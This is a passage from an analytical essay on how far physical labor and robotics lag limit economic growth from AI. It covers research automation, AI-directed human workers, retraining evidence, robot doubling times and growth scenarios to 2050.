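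A shortage of labor is only part of what slows experiments. If a vaccine trial has to follow people for two years, a robot that gives the injections doesn't shorten it. More labor does let a laboratory run more tests at once. Suppose each test of a compound takes a month and ten technicians can run ten tests in that time. A hundred technicians could test a hundred compounds in a month, but ten tests that each depend on the previous result would still take ten months. Intelligence can help with both problems, by choosing better compounds to test or by finding a way to skip half of the steps.

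Amodei therefore expects bottlenecks to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to gradually find ways around them, for example by replacing some animal trials with cell experiments. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This is a tenfold acceleration, the same figure Benjamin Jones uses for transformative AI. By Jones's arithmetic, it would require AI to take over at least half of what biologists do, so Amodei's forecast is partly a claim about how much laboratory work AI can handle, through automated equipment or otherwise. His examples show that some bottlenecks can shrink, but not how quickly, and a tenfold acceleration in biology would not by itself speed up the rest of the economy tenfold.

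### How much growth comes from research?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, raises a different objection, that research may matter less to growth than this argument assumes. American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research and development (R&D). Adding public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more equipment and buildings per worker (capital deepening), and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

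Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. The United States spends about twenty times as much on labor in general as on research labor. They also point out that most of the benefits of research go to people other than the company that pays for it, so AI companies have a reason to sell ordinary work first.

The one-fifth figure probably understates what research contributed. New technology makes investment more profitable, so some capital deepening happens because of research. If capital earns a third of income and grows in line with output, an improvement in technology eventually raises output per worker by one and a half times its direct effect. Research would then account for about 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or nearly a third. But this estimate comes from a period when people did the research and spending on it was a small part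 of the economy, so it can't show what would happen if research effort grew a thousandfold.

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if it were used for nothing else. For a rich country growing at 2 percent, that would be the largest acceleration in modern times, though growth would still not be explosive. Their main claim is about which use of AI would be worth most, and it could be true even if automated research were enough to transform the economy.

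Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI research can accelerate by itself for long. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If ideas and experiments replace each other no better than labor and capital do in American factories, where one study puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.7, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They disagree with Tadepalli largely because the two models leave out different things. Tadepalli's model lets AI take over more and more research tasks but ignores the computing that experiments need, while theirs makes experiments the main limit. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for ideas and experiments.

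Critics have replied that companies may automate AI research unusually early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive replacement could pay for itself. AI companies know the work well and have records of how their own staff do it, and few regulations prevent them from automating it. Mistakes are also less harmful than in surgery, since a researcher can discard nine bad ideas and keep the tenth. Another reply is that coding tools became good only recently, so the lack of a research boom after earlier tools is weak evidence about the effects of better ones.

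These are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated before nursing, but weaker reasons to expect automated research in general, because an AI company's research is far easier to do from a computer than a hospital's research is.

### Which research needs hands?

Erdil and Barnett listed fourteen tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. Of the five most important tasks, only standardizing drug doses and manufacturing procedures qualified. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely.

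This count doesn't measure how many tasks require physical work. Planning and directing studies failed the test because it takes coordination and long-term judgement, but a sufficiently capable AI could do it remotely. Preparing tissue samples and operating an electron microscope require a person or machine in the room. A remote AI worker could therefore do a larger share of the research than six tasks in fourteen, though clearly not all of it.

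Fields of research also differ greatly. The entries below are rough judgements:

| Field | What AI could do at a computer | What needs hands or equipment | Waiting that more hands wouldn't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly everything | Almost nothing | Almost none |
| Software and AI | Designing, coding, testing | Building and running data centers | Long training runs |
| Chips | Circuit design, simulation | Fabrication, physical testing | Time in the factory |
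| Materials | Predicting promising compounds | Making and measuring samples | Tests of aging and wear |
| Drugs | Choosing targets, designing molecules | Laboratory work, manufacture, patient care | Growth, recovery, side effects that appear late |

Research in mathematics and software needs the least physical work. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced results from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and keep improving the best ones. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices in 48 steps, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which the company says recovers about 0.7 percent of its computing resources. A computer could check both results, and nobody had to build anything physical to use them.

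AlphaEvolve also proposed a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips. This was also cognitive work, but it could save nothing until a factory had made the new chip. As chip design gets faster, fabrication takes up a growing share of the total time. If design and fabrication each take a year, instant design only halves the wait for the next generation of chips.

GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, suggests new materials far faster than chemists can make them. Automated laboratories are an attempt to close this gap. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California ran for 17 days. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the results, while software chose what to try next. The A-Lab's developers reported that it made roughly two thirds of the compounds they requested. Other chemists disputed that these were new materials, arguing that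 the software had misread the measurements.

The robots worked, and the dispute was about how to interpret the results, so automating the physical work may not be the hardest part. Engineers can control conditions in a laboratory much as they do in a factory, so research could lose many of its physical bottlenecks well before construction or nursing does. But engineers have to design each automated laboratory for a limited set of procedures, and technicians still supply and repair it.

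Drugs are the hardest case in the table. Researchers test a molecule in cells, then usually in animals, then in people, and most candidates fail. AI could help most by reducing failures. If one candidate in ten succeeds and better predictions raise that to one in five, trials using the same clinics and nurses could yield twice as many new drugs. Each successful drug would still take years, so the number of new drugs could rise long before the time from idea to patient fell much.

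### From an idea to output

A new idea adds nothing to output until someone uses it, and ideas come into use in different ways. Better route-planning software can reach every delivery driver's phone within a week. If it lets each driver make 10 percent more deliveries, it raises the productivity of physical work without new machines or anyone to install them. Ideas like this are the best candidates for growth without robots.

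Most ideas about physical things spread more slowly. Suppose AI designs a home heating system that uses half as much energy as existing ones and costs the same. Heating systems last about twenty years, so owners replace about 5 percent of them each year. After five years, a quarter of homes have the new design, and energy use for heating has fallen by about 12 percent. If AI invented an even better system in the second year, it would not help owners who had just bought the first one.

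To reach every home in five years, installers would have to fit four times as many systems a year. Former office workers could train for the job, but that would take time, and they would need vans and tools. If AI found a design that two people could fit in half a day instead of two days, the existing workforce could do all the extra work, though people would still carry every unit into the house.

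## People doing physical work under AI direction

Until robots can do physical jobs such as fitting heating systems, people have to do them, and some researchers think this human labor could support a very large rise in output. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made an early case for this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. In his scenario, people would be "more valuable for their hands than their heads". Untrained workers would have a smartphone and headset, through which an AI would see what they see and tell them what to do.

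The idea combines two mechanisms. People who lose office jobs could move into physical ones, increasing the number of physical workers. AI could also increase what each worker produces by coaching them, planning the work so that they wait less, and designing things that need less handling. Either could happen without the other. For example, a million accountants could become builders but spend much of their time waiting because their sites are badly planned.

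### Where a tenfold gain comes from

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe "AI-directed human labour" as the first stage of a rapid expansion of physical production, before robot factories take over. By multiplying three gains, they estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold.

They expect better direction to make the average worker about twice as productive. In the studies they cite, the best workers in a firm, roughly the top one in 740, produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. They expect better management to make the average firm about three times as productive, because firms near the top are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average one. They also think office workers switching to manual labor "could easily be another 2X", but they give no source.

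The table compares their figures with the low and high ends of the ranges they cite. For the number of manual workers, the low figure is the 44 percent of Americans in manual occupations plus half of everyone else, assuming that half switches to manual work. The high figure assumes everyone else switches.

| Source of gain | Low | Davidson and Hadshar | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
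| Better-run firms | 1.7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| More manual workers | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Physical output multiplied by | 4 | 12, which they round to about 10 | 17 |

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Even the estimates in the low column may be too high. Top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. The best workers may also be stronger, more practised or more willing to work hard, and instructions can't give other workers these qualities. Davidson and Hadshar anticipate this objection and reply that today's best workers may be well short of what a human body can do, which is possible but hard to check.

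Shulman guessed at a gain of five to ten times from another route, raising workers everywhere to the productivity of workers in rich countries. He called this view naive because it ignores the time needed to build new tools. That omission matters a lot, because a road crew with shovels can't keep up with a crew that has an excavator, however good the AI's advice is.

### Would office workers move?

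A mass move out of offices has not begun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Their employment is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Evidence about such moves therefore has to come from smaller groups who lost their jobs for other reasons.

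Some of the evidence on retraining is encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examines 1.9 million spells of government-funded job training in the United States between 2012 and 2024. It compares the trainees with similar workers who received only job-search help. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised quarterly earnings by about $1,000 before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed occupations.

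Jobs less exposed to AI are not necessarily physical, so the study can't show how many workers moved into physical work. In an earlier version, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) also found that the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of workers. If AI displaced tens of millions of people at once, they would compete for the same jobs, and each would probably gain much less.

Older research on displaced workers is less encouraging. A 1993 study by Louis Jacobson and two co-authors, which Kording and Marinescu cite, found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling firms still earned about 25 percent less several years later.

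Office workers may cope better than most. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, found that of the 37.1 million Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-average capacity to handle a job change. Their measure covers savings, age, local job market density and how well skills transfer, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Savings would help someone through an apprenticeship, but skills that transfer from one office to another are worth little if AI does the work in both.

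A laborer can be useful on a building site within weeks, while an American electrician usually serves an apprenticeship of four or five years. If every qualified electrician trained one apprentice at a time for four years, the number of electricians could at most double every four years, ignoring retirements. Training would therefore delay the move by years, though probably not by decades.

The rush to build data centers has raised demand for tradespeople faster than that. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimates that American construction needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026, according to Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC. An electrician in Abilene, Texas, told CNBC that he knew of a company that had lost 42 workers in one day, and that data centers paid "at least triple" what he could.

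His case is probably extreme. Data center jobs pay about 32 percent more than other construction work, according to hiring platform figures cited in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. The article also cites an industry survey in which 58 percent of construction firms said data centers were increasing competition for workers.

Much of this movement is between building sites. An electrician who leaves a homebuilder for a data center doesn't increase the total amount of physical work done, and the houses take longer to build. Companies are also paying to train newcomers, but on a smaller scale. Google plans to help 25,000 veterans, service members and military spouses into skilled trades, according to Financial Express' *Google says data centers creating hundreds of trade jobs*. That is about 7 percent of the extra workers the trade group says construction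 needs in 2026 alone. Most office workers still have their jobs, so the boom doesn't show how many would switch to the trades if the alternative were unemployment.

### Coaching novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI could coach beginners through difficult manual work. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn a series of biological procedures without a teacher. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

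The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about which group was better. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

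The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect, although the chance of completing a task is different from output per worker.

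Some of the failures came from bad advice. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that newer models might not make. Other difficulties had more to do with how people learn manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to put into words.

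The trial also differed from what Shulman had in mind, which was a coach that watches all the time and can interrupt. Participants had to stop and ask for help, and 40 percent of those with AI never sent it a picture. The result is therefore a poor guide to what continuous coaching could do. It does show that AI has to compete with free videos, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, although biologists normally learn this from a mentor.

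AI coaching has had moderate effects on desk work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a field experiment in which AI assistance raised customer support agents' productivity by 15 percent on average and by up to 30 percent for the less experienced. Highly skilled agents gained very little. If manual work is similar, coaching would multiply output by perhaps 1.15 to 1.3 instead of 2. It would help newcomers most, which makes it more valuable if large numbers of office workers are switching jobs.

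### Building a data center

AI may help more with planning and design than by coaching workers. The entries below are rough judgements about what AI could do for a data center without robots.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What still takes people or time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nearly all of it | Soil tests and site surveys |
| Permits and grid connection | Preparing applications | Hearings, official decisions, new power lines |
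| Foundations and frame | Scheduling crews and deliveries | Digging, pouring, lifting, waiting for concrete to harden |
| Power and cooling | Spotting clashes between pipes and cables in advance | Pulling cable, joining pipes, mounting equipment |
| Testing | Diagnosing faults | Reaching and replacing the faulty part |

AI can help finish one building sooner without increasing the number of buildings completed each year. Suppose a data center takes a year to design and permit and two years to build. If AI cuts design and permitting to two months, the data center opens ten months earlier. But if construction crews were already busy on other sites, they will complete no more buildings per year than before unless AI also reduces the crew hours each building takes.

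Suppose an electrician on the site spends three hours of an eight-hour shift waiting for parts, instructions or other crews, one hour correcting mistakes, and four hours installing equipment. Perfect planning would recover the four hours lost to waiting and mistakes, doubling the electrician's output. Further gains would require changing the installation itself.

Better design could reduce installation time. Suppose half of the installation moves to a factory, where the same work takes a third of the time. Equipment that took four hours to install now takes two hours on site and forty minutes in the factory. Together with perfect planning, this triples output per worker, which happens to match Davidson and Hadshar's figure for better-run firms. These numbers are invented, but they show how output could triple without anyone working faster.

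Shulman was more optimistic, supposing that physical hand motions might be only about 10 percent of work. Taken literally, that would allow a tenfold gain in productivity. But builders spend much of the rest of their day climbing, carrying and holding things steady, and no plan can remove all of that.

### A gain that can happen only once

Based on Davidson and Hadshar's sources, people working under AI direction could multiply physical output by at most about 17. A factor of about four looks more plausible. That would require AI coaching to multiply output by 1.3, better planning and design to double it, and half of all non-manual workers to move into physical work. Even then, the larger workforce would need enough tools, vehicles and materials.

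Multiplying this fourfold rise by the earlier estimates of the gain from unlimited cognitive work would count some of the benefit of better planning twice, because those estimates already include it.

All of these are level effects, because nobody can use the same source of gain again. Planners can't remove the same idle hour twice, and an accountant who has already become an electrician can't add to the number of electricians by retraining. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect this stage to hit "natural limits". How fast the economy grows in the meantime depends on how long the change takes:

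| Rise in physical output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 15% a year | 7% a year |
| Tenfold | 26% a year | 12% a year |

If total output rose in step with physical output over a decade, the tenfold rise would be explosive growth. The fourfold rise would fall short of that but would still be faster than any rich country has grown in modern times. Once the gains ran out, growth would depend on new ideas, more people or robots.

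### What physical workers would earn

Tradespeople are benefiting from the present shortage of their labor, but displaced office workers would compete with them. In Kording and Marinescu's model, once AI has automated all intelligence tasks, wages are higher than before automation if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical output is 0.5, but much lower if it is about 0.9. A lower σ means a more severe physical bottleneck, so anyone who expects severe bottlenecks should also expect physical workers to be well paid.

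AI direction could help newcomers to physical work at the expense of people who already have a trade. Electricians earn more than laborers partly because their skills take years to learn. If a beginner directed by AI through a headset could do most of an electrician's work, that premium would shrink, even if average pay for physical work went up. Davidson and Hadshar similarly suggest that wages might become more equal as AI direction makes workers more interchangeable.

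Greater productivity can also reduce demand for a trade's labor. Suppose better planning and coaching let electricians wire a house in five hours instead of ten, and the price of the job halves. If customers order only 50 percent more wiring, the total hours of work fall by a quarter. Growth elsewhere in the economy could make up for this if richer households renovate more and firms build more.

High wages for physical work might last only until robotics catches up with AI. Restrepo concludes that once computing power can do all valuable work, including physical work, wages move toward the cost of the computing needed to replace a person. If robots took over most wiring in ten years, someone who started a five-year electrical apprenticeship now would have only about five years of full pay to recover the cost of retraining.

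## A permanent cap or a temporary delay

Any cap that human physical work puts on output would end once robots could do that work. The formula for the cap includes σ and shares of income, but not how long robots will take to reach that point. Suppose automating cognitive work doubles output over ten years, after which growth returns to normal. If robots can do the physical work after three years, the economy never reaches the cap. If they take fifty, people spend forty years in an economy that is richer than today's but grows no faster. Economists who agree on every number in the formula could therefore still disagree about whether anyone now working will see explosive growth.

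### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo asks which kinds of work an economy could leave to people forever and still keep growing. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. He calls work supplementary if output can keep growing while both its amount and its value stay bounded. He suggests that hospitality, literature, design and academic economics may be supplementary.

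A bottleneck in this sense doesn't have to cap output. Every task in the CES function is a bottleneck, because an hour of any fixed input becomes more valuable as output grows, but output is capped only if σ is below 1.

As well as assuming that computers can eventually do all work at a finite cost, Restrepo assumes that computing resources grow without limit. The amount of any one kind of work is then:

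X = L + Q/α

L is the human labor assigned to it, Q is the computing power assigned to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labor. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as part of Q and assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need.

Suppose AI designs all the buildings and people put on all the roofs. More computing power produces more designs but no more roofs, so an hour of roofing becomes more valuable relative to computing power. Once that hour is worth more than α units of computing power, it becomes profitable to use computers and machines for roofing. The same happens to every other bottleneck. Supplementary work can stay human because its value may never rise that high.

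If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes:

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power that human workers save by working, and A is a constant. With H at 10, doubling Q from 100 to 200 raises output by 91 percent, and doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 raises output by 99 percent. Output therefore eventually grows at about the same rate as computing power, even without new technology.

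If AI also does the research, growth is faster by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, computing power that grew by 30 percent a year would raise output by 40 percent a year. Growth would still be steady, because it can accelerate only if the growth of computing power accelerates.

Restrepo takes the growth of Q as given, which is a bigger assumption for physical work such as roofing than for bookkeeping. When Q includes the energy and machines that do physical work, its growth depends on building power plants and more machines. Until robots can build them, physical labor may limit how fast Q grows.

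### Where 92 years comes from

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that physical tasks take much more computation to automate than cognitive ones. In his example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 calculations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. People supply 10^9 hours of labor a year. Computing power starts at 10^22 calculations a year and grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, or about 22 percent a year.

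AI can do all the cognitive work once computing power reaches 10^14 × 10^9, or 10^23, which is ten times the starting amount. That takes ln(10)/0.2, or 11.5 years. Physical work requires 10^30, which is 10^8 times the starting amount and takes ln(10^8)/0.2, or 92 years.

The growth rate is in the denominator, so a faster rate shortens both waits in proportion. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a continuous rate of 0.92. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on how efficiently the chips run them, grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. Bara's other numbers then give:

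| Yearly growth of computing power | Cognitive work automated after | Physical work automated after | Robotics lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent (Bara) | 11.5 years | 92 years | 81 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 20 years | 18 years |
| 4.6-fold | 1.5 years | 12 years | 11 years |

None of these rates can safely be extrapolated over several decades. Twenty years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply chip sales, measured by computing power, by about a hundred million. Epoch AI reports that this growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 4.6-fold figure covers a single year, and a cheaper way to run a coding agent may not help with robots at all.

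A bigger problem is that Bara's starting values for computing and labor are both far too low. He cites 10^22 as the world's AI computing capacity per second, but his example uses it as the total for a year, which has about 32 million seconds. His 10^9 hours of labor is a year of full-time work for only about 500,000 people. Correcting the yearly total and assuming 3.5 billion workers who each supply 2,000 hours means that physical automation needs about 22,000 times the starting computing power. The wait falls to 50 years at Bara's growth rate and 11 years at the 2.5-fold rate.

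The corrected figures also imply that in 2025 the world had several hundred times the computing power it needed to automate all cognitive work. People were still doing most of that work, so either something other than computing power was missing, or Bara's estimate of the computing power needed for cognitive work is far too low. Restrepo distinguishes a transition limited by computing power from one limited by algorithms. If algorithms have been holding back cognitive automation, they may be holding back physical automation too, and no one can predict from chip sales when better algorithms will be invented.

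Even a 92-year lag wouldn't stop growth in Bara's example, because he sets σ at 1. Cognitive and physical work have equal weight, so once AI does the cognitive work and people still do all the physical work, output grows half as fast as computing power, or about 10 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, output would level off. Bara also considers physical bottlenecks that no amount of computing power can automate. In his example, workers would then keep half of all income permanently.

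### Will researchers go where the bottleneck is?

Cheap cognitive work makes physical automation more profitable. Suppose cognitive labor, physical labor and capital each earn a third of GDP, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, and AI makes cognitive work unlimited. Output rises by half, and physical workers earn half of the new output, so their total pay rises from a third of the old GDP to three quarters of it. Machines that could replace them would be worth more than twice as much as before. Even if all the displaced office workers moved into physical jobs, total pay for physical work would still double.

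Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the response to this incentive because, as Coey objected, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Progress that doubles machines' productivity at bookkeeping also doubles it at plumbing, so plumbing stays just as far behind. Coey suggests giving the model several stocks of ideas, so that researchers could concentrate on plumbing. He admits that proposing this change is much easier than building the model.

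How much this matters depends on how strongly progress responds to effort. Davidson and Hadshar cite Goldman Sachs estimates that robot costs recently fell by 40 percent a year, compared with the 15 to 20 percent the bank had forecast. Falling costs help only with jobs that robots are able to do. If a robot could do a job but cost 32 times too much, a 40 percent annual decline would make it competitive in about seven years, while a decline of 15 to 20 percent would take 15 to 21 years.

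Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives reasons why intelligence and money may not be enough. Robots lack the huge sets of examples that language models learned from. Google tried to collect data with an "arm farm", where robot arms practised around the clock, but later closed it. An AI can test a new method for training language models entirely inside a computer, but testing a new method for training robots eventually requires real robots, which are slower and more expensive to run.

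Robot hands are another problem. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2, now more than a decade old, could carry 9. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while a Unitree robot hand has 94 sensors. Better hands may require new materials for artificial muscle and skin. AI could suggest designs and reduce the number of prototypes, but engineers would still need a month to test whether a hand can survive a month of hard use.

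A reader of that article objected that people can learn to operate a remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI at least as capable as people could too. Robotics would then need no separate breakthrough in control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a similar argument. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses that have no sense of touch.

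These examples are good evidence that much physical work doesn't need a hand as dexterous as a human's. They are weaker evidence about speed and reliability, though a slow robot can still be useful. A robot that worked at a quarter of a person's pace but ran day and night all week would do about as much as a person working 40 hours. That pace might be fine for assembling cabinets, but not for catching a patient who is about to fall.

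Remote-controlled robots could also help show which side is right. If a skilled electrician could rewire an old house through a robot, only the control would be missing, and an AI that had mastered remote work might soon supply it. If the electrician couldn't, the lag would include the time needed to develop better hardware. The tasks that Binder and the reader mention for today's general-purpose robots, such as folding laundry and clearing a table, suggest a short lag for light handling but are little evidence about the building trades.

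### When robots can build robots

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, factories and power plants, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Growth then depends on the doubling time, which is how long the machines take to double their own number. A doubling time of one year means growth of 100 percent a year, two years means 41 percent, and four years means 19 percent. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the number of industrial robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, which is growth of about 12 percent a year.

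Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to direct them. One method compares what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The factories add about half that value each year, which implies a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less.

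Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories costs more than using existing ones, and building them quickly costs even more. Allowing for both raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labor then lowers it to about one year.

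Davidson and Hadshar's main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, while the end of their appendix gives "a few years". If "a few" means three, growth would be 26 percent a year, which is near the threshold for explosive growth, instead of 100 percent.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink as manufacturers gain experience. From cost trends in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each, then three months each. If this pattern continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. They think physical limits would stop the doubling time from shrinking somewhere around days or weeks, based partly on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce. These estimates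 are speculative, since a factory that gets cheaper to build doesn't necessarily get quicker to build at the same rate.

### Counting what industries need from one another

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first post in a series on the forum LessWrong, estimates the doubling time from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An industry with only one product shows the idea. Let a be the share of its output that it uses up as materials and power, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k the equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. If it reinvests everything else, it grows at the rate:

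g = (1 − a − d)/k

If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 1, the industry grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years. The full calculation covers 398 American industries and finds the mix of them that can grow fastest together. This mix has much more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy, and far fewer consumer services.

Such an economy would double every 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in an emergency, allowing for construction delays and poorer ores. If factories never stopped, it would double every nine months. Both figures assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. With a more ordinary rate of saving, the doubling times would be 2.2 and 1.2 years. Robots and chips make up a small part of the total, so making them ten times as expensive changes the result little.

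*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lowers its estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months by assuming that factories change their production methods without inventing new ones. For example, factories without people need no offices, and some older methods use less machinery per ton of output because they rely on more labor, which robots would make cheap. This estimate is less certain because it depends on how far engineers could simplify equipment designed for other conditions.

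The tables can't show how quickly any single industry could expand. One commenter on the first post doubted that makers of advanced chips could double their output every year, whatever they spent. Fuel is a more definite limit, because creating enough factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Binder estimates that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

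Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries to start doubling at that pace. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two years to double again.

All these calculations begin after automation, so they provide no evidence about how long the lag would be. They do suggest that machines that mine, build and assemble would be enough to start the doubling, even if people still did all the nursing and cooking. The robotics lag for growth in physical output could therefore be shorter than the lag for household robots. Binder counts physical output without converting it to GDP, so it remains unclear whether GDP would grow as fast.

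Full automation of industry may not be necessary at first either. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because workers displaced from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones. This follows from the earlier formula for displaced inputs with σ at zero, the most pessimistic value. At σ = 0.5, the limit would be 400-fold. But a 20-fold rise takes a little over four doublings, so if each took two years, engineers would have less than nine years to automate the last tasks before growth stalled. The displaced workers would also need to retrain within that time.

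### Output in 2050 under three lags

The calculation below compares lags of 3, 10 and 30 years under these assumptions:

- AI becomes able to do all cognitive work at the start of 2030, when output is 1.
- Until robots can do physical work, output grows by an ordinary 3 percent a year. Cognitive automation also doubles it, spread evenly over ten years.
- Once robots can do physical work, all growth comes from them. In the fast case, the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes 2.2. In the slow case, every doubling takes five years.
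- Nothing else, such as war, regulation or a shortage of energy, interrupts growth.

| Robotics lag | Robots ready in | Output in 2050, fast case | Output in 2050, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2033 | 160 | 14 |
| 10 years | 2040 | 36 | 11 |
| 30 years | 2060 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Without any automation, output would be 1.8. The 160 is not a forecast, because it combines a cap measured in GDP with doublings measured in physical output, and because an economy that large would need very different sources of energy and materials. But the table does show that much of the dispute is about when robots arrive. In the fast case, delaying their arrival from 2033 to 2060 cuts output in 2050 by a factor of about 45, with σ and the cap unchanged.

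The delay affects output less in the slow case. Waiting ten years for robots instead of three lowers output only from 14 to 11, because cognitive automation and ordinary growth together raise it by about 10 percent a year in the meantime. Shortening the lag therefore raises output much more if the machines can copy themselves quickly.

The height of the cap, and therefore the value of σ, matters much more if capable robots arrive long after cognitive AI than if they arrive soon after. With a 30-year lag, output in 2050 would be 2.1 if cognitive automation added Jones and Tonetti's 18 percent, and 18 if it raised output tenfold, as Barnett thinks likely. With a three-year lag, the higher cap would raise output in the fast case only from about 140 to 260.

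In this calculation, even a 30-year lag would be a temporary delay, not a permanent cap. Robots would arrive in 2060, and the fast case would reach an output of 160 in about 2073, 23 years later than with a three-year lag.

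## What growth forecasts assume about physical work

Any forecast of growth from AI depends on some assumption about robots doing physical work, though forecasters rarely give a date for it. Many leave robots out, while others assume that, with enough computing power, AI will learn physical tasks such as rewiring a house just as it learns other tasks.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares nine estimates published between 2023 and 2025. By 2035, the gap between the highest and lowest is nearly a quadrillion dollars. The comparison applies each source's growth rate to American GDP, although some of the sources model world output or productivity in dozens of countries. It also charts estimates of what AI will save in offices alongside estimates that assume AI can eventually do everything.

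### Estimates that leave robots out

The lowest forecasts use Hulten's theorem. It implies that, for small changes, the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) roughly equals the share of the economy's costs that AI affects, times the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI, times the cost saving on each use.

In an example from Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), labor earns 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of labor's tasks, and people use it for 40 percent of that work. Each use lowers the task's cost by about 36 percent (0.45 in logarithms). Total factor productivity then rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. Physical work that AI doesn't affect adds nothing to this gain.

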